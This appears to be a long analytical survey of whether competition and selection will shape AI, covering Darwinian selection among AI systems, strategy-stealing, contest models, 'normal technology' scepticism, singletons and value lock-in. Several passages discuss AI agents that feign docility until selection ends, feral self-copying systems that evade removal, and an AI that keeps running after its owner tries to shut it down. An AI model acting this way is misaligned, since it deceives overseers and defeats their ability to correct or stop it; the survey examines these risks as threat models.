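Here z is a trait, such as an agent's readiness to deceive, and w is the number of copies an agent leaves. Bars mark averages, so Δz̄ is the change in average readiness to deceive from one generation to the next. The first term is positive if deceitful agents leave more copies than honest ones, and negative if they leave fewer. The second term covers changes during copying, as when a developer edits each new version to make it more honest. Lewontin's conditions don't determine whether either term is positive or negative for deceit. The signs depend on who decides which agents to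 copy, and on what those people want and can see.

### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many animals that are meek, obedient and slow to bite. An aggressive dog often dies early or leaves no puppies, because people decide which dogs breed. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses.

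Boudry and Friederich use a test from biology to tell the two apart. A population is domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems looked thoroughly domesticated to them. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

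Boudry and Friederich also describe several ways in which AI development differs from textbook evolution. Engineers partly understand what they are changing and can make large leaps, while mutation mostly takes small steps. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lines of descent and, Boudry and Friederich argue, weakens selection somewhat. But borrowing can also spread a dangerous trait much faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different lineages, and AI systems might take in ready-made code in a similar way.

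Hendrycks could still reply that fierce competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that two technologies, aviation and nuclear power, became safer under competition. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of electricity, even counting the accidents, although critics once expected rivalry among nuclear power companies to weaken safety standards.

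The airline example works because the people who buy tickets share the risk of a crash. Much of the harm from an AI agent could fall on others, such as customers it misleads, and a firm that profits from misleading customers has no reason to breed that behavior out. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulation and liability law partly explain the outcomes in their examples, and that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand so little about how it works. On the last point, they reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though they grant that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

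Domestication depends on how much a bad trait increases the number of copies an AI leaves, how often anyone notices the trait, and whether those who notice want it gone. All three can be measured, at least in principle. Suppose an honest sales agent leaves 100 copies in the next round, and a version that lies sells 10 per cent more and would leave 110. If owners catch and withdraw a fifth of the liars, the lying version leaves 88 and gradually disappears. Owners need to catch just over 9 per cent of the liars for the honest version to win. If lying doubled the number of copies, they would need to catch more than half. Experiments with competing language models have begun to measure how much bad traits increase copying.

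The second is harder, because a capable AI agent that understood its makers were selecting for docility could act docile until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich call this argument potentially circular, since an agent with such a plan must already be selfish. But selfishness might first arise by accident in training, rather than through selection, and concealment would then protect it. Boudry and Friederich allow for catastrophes of that sort but set them aside as not Darwinian, which is fair in a paper about natural selection but does not reduce the risk.

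Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took the argument further in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone imposing it. Boudry quotes their objections to the comparison with domestic animals and answers them in turn in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

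One objection is that farmers breed animals for their milk or the colour of their coats, which leaves the animals as easy to control as before. But developers select AI for intelligence, and people can control animals because animals are less intelligent. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This is a poor example, because he and Friederich observe in their paper that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI that has one.

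Boudry does better against the objection that AI has no single breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), hobbyists, criminals and competitors can all modify it, and Müller and his colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred dogs for thousands of purposes, so dogs diverged instead of converging on one vicious type. If a fraudster breeds an AI system to deceive, the harm comes from the fraudster's aims. This is a good reply to the claim that selection among AI systems is blind. But the victim is still harmed, and the reply does not address what happens if the fraudster's version makes money and others copy it.

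Müller and his colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how close current techniques come to an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents and the system keeps an archive of the results. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry notes that agents produce offspring largely on the basis of their scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. He contrasts this with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody gave the programs a goal, yet parasites appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra shows that blind selection among programs can produce exploitation that nobody designed, though it did so with very simple programs in a sealed environment.

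Everyone in this dispute agrees that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money, selection would favour those that were best at surviving and hardest to switch off. Removing only some of them would make matters worse, because it would leave the ones able to evade removal, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. HUN-REN reports that Müller and his colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

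Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI helps hunt the feral systems and neither side wins for good. The comparison holds only while the defenders adapt as fast as the attackers. Human programmers have so far written the improvements to both viruses and antivirus software, so the two have moved at similar speeds, but feral AI that could improve itself would not have to wait for a programmer.

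### How fast selection would work

If selection does favour careless groups, how long a careful group lasts depends on how much more slowly it grows. Let *p* be the careful group's share of an economy, or of a population of AI systems, and let a careless group hold the rest. If the careful group's growth rate is lower by *d* a year, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' shares, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by *d* every year.

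The natural logarithm of the odds falls from about 2.197 at 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) to −2.197 at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9). This fall of 4.394 takes 4.394/*d* years. With a gap of one percentage point a year, the careful group goes from 90 per cent to 10 per cent in about 439 years. With a gap of ten points, it takes about 44 years.

In 439 years a society can notice the problem, argue about it and change its laws many times, whereas 44 years is about one working life. The early stages are also easy to overlook. At a gap of one percentage point, a careless group that starts with a 1 per cent share needs 240 years to reach 10 per cent, and for most of that time it looks like a fringe.

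Software could make the gap *d* large even if carelessness brought only a modest advantage. If being careful always reduced a group's growth rate by a tenth, for example, the gap would widen as growth sped up.

| The careless group doubles every | Gap *d* (percentage points a year) | Years for the careful to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.35 | about 1,270 |
| year | 6.9 | about 63 |
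| month | 83 | about 5 |

In every row the change takes about 63 doublings of the careless group. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every month or so, which would put it in the bottom row. If competitors grow that fast, a handicap that human societies have lived with for centuries could decide the outcome in about five years.

A group's share can fall without its welfare falling. If the careful group grows by 2 per cent a year and the careless by 3, the careful group is more than six thousand times its original size after 439 years. It has lost its majority but is much richer. The loss matters if the careless can use their majority to coerce the careful or outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear AI-run businesses will do. The calculation also assumes that the growth gap, *d*, stays constant, but a tax, a law or the careful group's own efforts to catch up could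 shrink it.

### Whether the careful can copy the careless

The strongest reply to this line of argument rests on that last possibility. Carl Shulman made it about the far future in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two advanced civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything and use up much of it to expand slightly faster.

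Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be "almost exactly as competitive", because they can also expand at close to the maximum speed. They can send out their ships first and build the happy societies behind the frontier, where doing so no longer slows them down. Caring about happiness therefore has little effect on how fast they expand, so *d* in the notation above is close to zero. Shulman also notes that if the two civilisations split the universe evenly without wasting it, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had taken it all.

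Paul Christiano generalised the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could adopt it and an extra move never hurts. Christiano's version concerns influence over the long-run future. Suppose people hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals hold 1 per cent. If people can match, in proportion, any strategy those systems use to gain influence, they should end up with about 99 per cent of it.

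Copying doesn't have to be immediate to limit the loss. Suppose a careful group has 90 per cent of the total, and a new practice gives its careless rivals an extra ten percentage points of growth a year. If the careful group adopts the practice after five years, its share falls to about 85 per cent and then stops falling. Selection reduces the careful group's share as much as the arithmetic predicts only if something prevents the group from copying for a long time.

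Christiano treats strategy-stealing as an assumption to examine, and discusses many ways it could fail. One is that alignment is difficult. A reckless company can hand its decisions to a powerful AI system it does not understand. A careful company can copy this only by becoming reckless, unless someone has found a way to make such systems reliably do what their owners want. Until then, *d* includes whatever the careful company loses by going without these systems or by checking them properly. Hendrycks's agent that never breaks the law has the same problem, because its rival's advantage comes from breaking the law. The blackmailers whom MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine also get their advantage from doing what their opponents will not, since they do not care whether their own members survive.

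Waiting can also mean giving up too much. A civilisation with billions of years ahead can put off happiness for a few thousand and lose almost nothing, but people alive now can't put off their lives until a contest is over, and some contests may never be over. Shulman's Eudaimonians can relax once the frontier has passed, provided nobody can take their settled worlds from them. If the Locusts can turn round and attack, the Eudaimonians have to keep arming. Clarke and Whittlestone observe that actors who fail to cooperate must keep using some of their resources to stay competitive. That share might be small if defence takes few resources, but it could be most of what they have if attack takes few.

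Copying also does not improve a bad starting position, because it preserves each group's share. A group with good values that starts with 5 per cent of the world's computing power can expect to keep about 5 per cent.

The hardest case is one in which the winning strategy changes the competitor who adopts it. Strategy-stealing protects only values that a competitor can set aside and return to later. A state that conscripts its musicians can let them go home after the war, but a digital mind that deletes its love of music to work faster has nothing left that would make it want the music back. The pressure to edit preferences that Clarke and Whittlestone describe would be a pressure to change the values themselves.

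## The view that existing theories of competition already cover AI

Researchers who expect AI to change the nature of competition mostly base their arguments on existing theories. Dafoe measures competitive pressure with a type of contest model that economists have used for decades. Hendrycks relies on conditions that Lewontin set out for living things. Kulveit and colleagues use Tilly's account of how states came to need their citizens, and Drago and Laine use the record of oil exporters. A sceptic can fairly ask why AI requires a new theory if the existing ones explain the danger so well.

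Such sceptics claim that AI changes the numbers in theories that economists and political scientists already have, such as how much there is to win, how many rivals want it and how much of the damage falls on bystanders. If they are right, past cases are a good guide to what will happen and to which remedies work. They can still think that AI is powerful and dangerous.

### A technology like electricity

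Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that on their account it is also normal for a new technology to produce bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent actor to which the history of technology does not apply.

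Much of their argument concerns *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use. In slides on the essay for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Someone invents a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organisations adapt to them. Each stage has its own delays. A high score on a test of the model does not show that a product built on it is useful. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

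If societies adopt AI slowly, being first to invent it may matter less than it seems. A country whose laboratories are six months ahead has a small lead if its hospitals, courts and factories need twenty years to reorganise. The delay gives its rivals time to copy the invention and its government time to respond to the harm it causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI with methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and making it easy to stop. None of these methods depends on giving the system good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think directing and checking AI will become a large part of human work. If so, people would remain useful to firms and states, and competition would still reward those that trained their people well.

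They argue that companies cutting corners on safety to compete is an old problem with known solutions. American steamboat owners, meatpackers and mine owners all once did this. They could because passengers, customers and workers bore the harm and could not easily judge the risk. Regulation ended the practice by making the companies bear the cost. This argument is persuasive where a government is willing to regulate. In the United States, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.

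Dafoe agrees with much of this view. In his handbook chapter, he lists the typical effects of general purpose technologies, which he says are "not novel to AI". These technologies make economies grow, but they also disrupt the social relations that depended on older ways of working, and people who expect to lose may resist. Governments compete over them because great powers can hardly do without them. Most have peaceful and military uses that are hard to separate, which makes arms control especially difficult. But Dafoe treats this as only one of three ways to look at AI. The others are as an information technology and as an intelligence technology, and his worry that people may stop being useful falls under the last. He also expects AI to transform politics and the economy faster than most earlier general purpose technologies did.

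Economists also have existing categories for AI. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats it as capital, infrastructure, a general purpose technology and "synthetic labor". Economists can analyze each of these with standard theory, even when the conclusion is alarming. Hanson used only supply and demand to predict that the wages of brain emulations would fall close to the cost of running them.

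### The security dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and regulation works less well between states, which have no government above them. Political scientists explain this case with a different theory, the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to be safe make other states less safe, so all of them arm. This can happen even if no state wants war, because rivals cannot tell whether new weapons are for defence, or cannot be sure that they will stay that way.

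The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, applies the experience of the Cold War to AI. His main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He compares the period after its appearance to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic sees this lead as a way to keep democracies safe, but Ferguson thinks it gives the Chinese government rational grounds for fear, because the United States might use its advantage before China can catch up.

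He worries that China could then act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. That would challenge the United States to respond over an island whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He also draws his remedy from the Cold War, arguing for a détente based on AI arms control. It would be similar to the one after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers moved towards treaties that limited nuclear tests and weapons.

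Ferguson calls the comparison with nuclear fission imperfect, and the differences are large. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Private companies own the leading AI systems. Inspectors would find copies of a file much harder to count than missile silos. Yet theorists of the security dilemma already consider most of these differences. They ask whether attack is easier than defence, whether rivals can check each other's promises and how long a lead lasts. On the first question, Ferguson cites one analyst's argument that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all.

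### Monsters people already live with

Theories of firms and states seem less useful for answering the claim that AI would bring a new kind of competitor. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi responded to that claim in a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, where they called AI a "familiar-looking monster". AI researchers had been joking that language models were like shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rise against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for at least two centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. For example, no one decides the world price of wheat and no farmer can change it, but it can ruin a farmer who has made no mistakes.

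They later worked with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans on what markets, bureaucracies and AI have in common. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that all three compress what many people know into something others can use. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand, an official category condenses facts about a population, and a language model condenses a vast body of text. Each leaves things out, which sometimes does great harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few summary variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

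This comparison still allows AI to have large effects, since markets and bureaucracies helped transform the world in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Farrell and colleagues also say that the effects of large models differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. Sceptics therefore disagree about which existing theory fits AI, and someone who predicts its effects from the history of electricity may be wrong.

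If firms and states are already non-human systems, competition between non-human systems is not new. A large company can outlive its founders, pursue aims that few of its employees share, and close a factory without feeling anything. Dafoe draws a similar parallel between controlling AI and controlling corporations, armies and political parties. People have managed to control these institutions only with a patchwork of solutions that sometimes fails badly.

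Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that a ruler with AI could do without officials. Besides carrying out orders, officials have to weigh goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to balance reviving the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Software cannot calculate the right balance until someone has decided how much each goal matters, and officials at every level keep revising such decisions as they learn more. A simple view of bureaucracy, in which officials only distort their leaders' orders and obedient software would be an improvement, leaves out this work. Farrell and Shalizi quote Narayanan's 2026 verdict on a closely related view, that "almost everything about this naive mental model is wrong".

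Leaders also depend on information from their subordinates. Chinese provincial officials have manipulated growth figures because their careers depended on them. If their superiors relied on AI-written reports instead, the officials could manipulate the documents that the AI summarised. Repressive governments also suppress the open dissent that an AI system would need to learn from to predict unrest. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies that use AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect. If they are right, a state that dismissed most of its officials would understand its own country less well, and might lose ground to one that kept them.

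The reported abilities of a newer AI system, Mythos, weaken this position. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues compared large models to library catalogues and said that AI systems able to act on the world and revise their beliefs were still very far from human abilities. According to Ferguson, a year later Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and combined several flaws in Linux in a way that would give an attacker full control of a machine. Such a system can still compress human knowledge, but a library catalogue cannot find software flaws or combine them into an attack.

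The other weakness is that markets and bureaucracies have so far been made up of people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people has kept them roughly in line with human needs. A market in which nobody bought, sold or worked might process information much as markets do now, but it would lack the dependence on people that matters most to these researchers.

### A contest with numbers

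It is easier to judge whether AI changes only the inputs to a theory if there is a theory to put the inputs into. In a *contest model*, rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not get the spending back. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple and widely used version in 1980. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. One spends x, the other spends y, and the first wins with probability

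x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 0, each rival is equally likely to win, whatever they spend. At r = 1, a rival that spends twice as much as the other wins two times in three, and at r = 2 it wins four times in five.

If r = 1, the prize is worth 100 and both rivals spend 10, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A rival that spends 11 instead raises its chance to about 52.4 per cent. That gain is worth about 2.4 and costs only 1, so both rivals have a reason to spend more. They stop at 25 each, where one more unit of spending adds about one percentage point and so is worth roughly what it costs.

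To derive the general result, suppose each rival chooses its spending to maximise its expected winnings minus its costs, which for the first rival is 100·x^r/(x^r + y^r) − x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero, and then setting x = y because identical rivals spend the same amount, gives x = 25r.

At r = 1, each rival spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, the same chance as if neither had spent anything. Together they spend half the value of the prize. At r = 2, each spends 50, so their combined spending equals the whole prize. The formula does not hold above r = 2, because both rivals would lose on average and each would do better to stay out.

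| Contest | Each rival spends | Total spending | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, prize 100, r = 1 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Two rivals, prize 200, r = 1 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Four rivals, prize 100, r = 1 | 18.75 | 75 | 75% |
| Two rivals, prize 100, r = 2 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| Two rivals, prize 100, r = 1, one spends four times as effectively | 16 | 32 | 32% |

Doubling the prize doubles the spending, so the share wasted stays the same. With n rivals and r = 1, each spends 100(n − 1)/n². As more rivals join, each spends less but the total rises, reaching 90 with ten rivals. An unequal contest wastes less. If one rival's spending is four times as effective, it wins 80 per cent of the time, and both spend less than equal rivals would because an extra unit is less likely to change the result.

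Many claims about how AI affects the intensity of competition fit into this table. AI might offer a bigger prize, cheap copying might let in more rivals, and r might rise if a small lead in AI could decide the outcome. One rival might also pull far ahead, which would reduce the pressure to compete.

Under the same model, a more productive technology need not leave rivals better off. Narayanan, Kapoor and Justin Curl argued in 2026 that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. A lawsuit is a contest, so if AI lets both sides produce ten times as many arguments for the same money, x and y both rise tenfold in effect, neither side's chance of winning changes, and their bills need not fall.

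### Seat belts and the cost of keeping up

The rivals in the table waste their resources without hurting anyone outside the contest. Readers discussing Dafoe's 2020 essay online considered whether competition can erode safety in the same way. One agreed with him that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought he had the cause wrong. This reader blamed externalities, because an unsafe AI system can harm people who neither built nor bought it. The reader thought AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

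Another participant objected that carmakers had taken decades to fit seat belts as standard. The critic replied that drivers had not wanted them. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 per cent of its buyers took it. Even after the law required carmakers to install belts, decades passed before most Americans wore them. On this account, carmakers left out seat belts because competition led them to give customers what they wanted.

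Dafoe answered that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, not of a customer choosing between products. He also argued that rivals may give up safety even if the risk falls only on themselves. A competitor can rationally accept a greater chance of harm to keep up in a more intense contest, as the rivals in the model do when they each give up 25. He agreed that harm to others can make such a race much worse.

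The model supports Dafoe on this point, though the two sides were closer than they seemed. Dafoe counts harm between rivals as an externality too, while the critic was thinking of harm to third parties. In an ordinary market, sellers' efforts to beat one another also benefit customers, which can make up for the losing sellers' losses, but no customer gains from the spending in a pure contest for a fixed prize.

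The distinction matters for the remedy. Suppose each unit of spending in the first contest also does damage worth 1 to bystanders. The rivals do not bear this damage, so they still spend 50 between them, and the bystanders lose 50. If a government fines each rival 1 for every unit it spends, each cuts its spending from 25 to 12.5, and the damage halves. But a fine equal to the damage would not end the contest, and the rivals would still be better off if they could agree to spend nothing.

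If the government can fine only one of the rivals, that rival spends about 11 and the other about 22. The fined rival's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. Governments have faced this problem for as long as they have regulated industries with foreign competitors, and it is not specific to AI.

### Whether AI changes the model or its inputs

The sceptics have a strong case about how *intense* competition will be. A bigger prize, more rivals and a larger r all change the inputs to existing models, and economists had worked out the effects of such changes long before language models existed.

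The model is much less informative about what competition rewards. In the equation, x stands for whatever helps a rival win, whether that is educated citizens or data centres. If a state moved its spending from education to data centres, as Dafoe's argument about usefulness predicts, the sceptic could correctly say that the model had not changed, but the effect on children in that state's schools could still be enormous.

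*Who competes* is harder to fit into the contest model, which takes the number of rivals as given and assumes that each knows what the prize is worth to it. If a successful competitor can copy itself, the number of rivals depends on the contest, and if it can edit its own preferences, the value of the prize does too. Other existing theories can take over here, since biologists have long used models in which successful types multiply. The earlier calculation of how fast a careless group displaces a careful one uses such a model. But a sceptic who turns from economics to evolutionary biology to explain how firms compete has conceded that something important about the firms has changed.

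### When a correct theory is no comfort

A theory can accurately describe a change that is out of the ordinary. Ferguson, drawing on work by the historian Matthew Lowenstein, describes the decline of horses on American farms, from a peak of roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 to 1.6 million by 1974, a fall of 92 per cent. An economist in 1910 who foresaw cheap tractors could have predicted this decline with the ordinary theory of supply and demand, since buyers turn to a cheaper substitute when one appears.

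Ferguson thinks it quite plausible that he is in the position of such a horse, although he relies on Cold War history to understand rivalry between states. The two are consistent, because an old theory may describe how governments threaten each other even as the value of their citizens' work changes radically.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and objects that a gradual effect does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technology. This is a fair objection to any argument that rests on speed alone, since farming took thousands of years to spread and is still one of the two standard examples of a deep transition.

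*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts that AI is normal but draws a gloomy conclusion from it. It points out that farming and industry were normal in the same sense, and argues that both harmed most of the people they first affected, farming for millennia and industry for about a century. Some inventions, such as vaccines and refrigerators, did good almost at once. The essay suggests that technologies that change production and coordination, as AI clearly does, are different because they tend to help powerful groups first, sometimes at other people's expense.

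The wider historical survey in that essay is weak because the blogger asked ChatGPT for a list of major transformations and then for the case that each had harmed most people at first, which the blogger admits was a leading question. The two main examples do not depend on this survey, and they are evidence against reading "normal" as a promise that things will go well. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to bring serious harms of familiar kinds and want governments to deal with them.

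### What would show the view to be wrong

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their outlook may seem "almost tautological". They think it is worth stating because the opposite outlook seems just as obvious to people who expect superintelligence. Still, a contest model can fit almost any history if someone chooses r, the prize and the number of rivals afterward. The claim that existing theories are enough means little unless those theories rule out some outcomes in advance.

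According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, AI would count as a break with the past if simple trends stopped predicting its performance, if systems improved themselves without human oversight, or if harm grew faster than regulators' ability to limit it. It would also count if computing power, energy and data stopped being constraints, or if AI overwhelmed schools, labour markets and the law within months. These conditions mostly concern pace and control, so they could be a poor guide to whether competition has changed. AI could make most citizens unnecessary to their state over sixty years without meeting any of these conditions. States could also go on competing for skilled people as they do now, even if AI met several.

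The sceptics' own expectations suggest better tests. If AI spreads like earlier general purpose technologies, there should be a long gap between what it can do in a laboratory and what it does in hospitals and courts. Adoption figures will help test this, but a short gap would mainly show that the change was fast.

The sceptical view would be harder to defend if states stopped benefiting from education. Earlier general purpose technologies eventually created new work for people and rewarded countries that could train them for it. Suppose instead that some countries let their schools decay and paid a shrinking share of income to workers, yet for decades grew richer and stronger than better-educated rivals. An economist could explain this by pointing to a cheap enough substitute for labour, but past technologies would have been a poor guide to what makes a country strong.

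Farrell and Shalizi's account is also testable. They argue that AI systems do well on average but badly in rare or novel situations, so organisations that remove people from important decisions should suffer when something unexpected happens. If companies and government agencies with almost no staff repeatedly came through crises better than their rivals, this argument for keeping people would fail.

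The theory of externalities could fail in a different way. It implies that a race to cut corners will ease once those who cause harm have to pay for it, but this assumes that someone can be made to pay. If an AI system earned money, paid for its own computing and kept copying itself after its owner had tried to shut it down, a court would have nobody able to obey its orders.

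## The view that AI will concentrate power or end competition

In the contest model, both rivals spend less when one of them is far ahead, because extra effort seldom changes the result. Some researchers think AI could take this further and end competition, either because one actor gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it again or because the last few powerful actors find a way to stop competing. Farming and industry changed which societies were winning, but neither ended the competition between them.

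### One decision-maker at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called this end point a *singleton*, a world order in which one agency makes the final decisions. That agency can defeat any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code whose followers favour one another. If enough people followed it and could spot cheats, outsiders would have reason to join, and the code might come to coordinate everyone without a government.

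People and firms could still compete under a singleton, as they do inside a democratic state, but competition at the top, where nobody enforces any rules, would end. A government that fines only its own firms gives foreign firms an advantage, but under a singleton there are no foreign firms. Bostrom therefore expects that a singleton could prevent arms races and, when selection favours something harmful, change which traits succeed.

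The lack of rivals would also make a bad singleton worse than a bad state. Bostrom observes that when a state ruins its economy, others overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions trickle in, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this could happen under a singleton, because there would be no outside societies. Accounts that treat rivalry mainly as a threat to human values tend to omit this drawback of ending competition.

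Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, because fear of outsiders often held the larger units together and a singleton would have no outsiders to fear. The two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, he notes, and neither could disarm a great power.

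AI might offer a more direct route, because an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up. Clarke and Whittlestone compare such a sudden gain to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which they attribute partly to technological and strategic advantages. They also describe a slow route, in which a company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, wins more customers and can then afford even more of all three. If wages meanwhile fell to almost nothing as a share of income, the owners of AI could end up controlling the future without conquering anyone.

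A lead in AI would give its holder dominance over other societies only if the lead were large and lasting and the holder were willing to use it. The United States once had a nuclear monopoly and did not turn it into world rule.

### Values that no longer drift

Even an unchallenged ruler eventually dies, and the heirs usually want something different. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit. They claim AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, without error, far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

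Arithmetic shows why the first is plausible. Suppose a computer stores the statement, and each bit (each 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every year. After a million years a single copy is nearly useless, because each bit has about a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the computer keeps three copies and once a year corrects any bit that disagrees with the other two. An error goes uncorrected only if two copies flip in the same place in the same year. The chance of this happening to a given bit in a million years is about three in a million, and extra copies reduce it much further.

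Preserving an institution is harder than storing its values, because something has to read those values correctly and act on them. The words of a constitution can survive for centuries while judges change what they mean. An AI system might do better than judges, since a government could reload the original version to rule on new cases. But this works only if the original system had the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

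Karnofsky had earlier named lock-in as a weak point in his case for the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing argument, but they show at most that lock-in is feasible. People may never choose it or get the chance to.

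An institution would have little chance of locking in its values while strong rivals remained, because it could not hold all of them fixed if it had to keep adapting to survive. Competition among the most powerful institutions therefore has to end first, by conquest or by agreement. Riedel's definition reflects this. According to *What is lock-in?*, he counts values as locked in when there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change.

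### Promises that rivals can check

Agreement is the more hopeful route. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI systems might become better than people at making credible commitments, which are promises that others have good reason to believe even when breaking them would benefit whoever made them. Rivals could then avoid wars and arms races, and use the resources they save for things they value.

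In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals each spend 25 and make a net gain of 25 on average. If neither spent anything, each would gain 50 on average. A promise to spend nothing wouldn't hold, because if one rival kept it, the other could take the whole prize by spending 1. Suppose each rival hands its budget to an AI system whose instructions the other can read. Each system is told to spend nothing if the other has the same instructions, and to spend 25 otherwise. A rival that changed its system's instructions would face an opponent spending 25 and would gain at most 25 on average, so neither has a reason to change them.

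Clarke and Whittlestone mention similar proposals. AI might help write assurance contracts for nuclear disarmament, which would bind each state only once enough others had signed. AI monitoring of the riskiest biotechnology laboratories might let groups prove that they were limiting the danger to others. Clarke and Whittlestone caution that more deliberate control over the future is good only if the people in control have good values. In 2022 they also saw more investment in AI that worsens conflict than in AI that aids cooperation, and they expected AI to do harm in this area if that trend continued.

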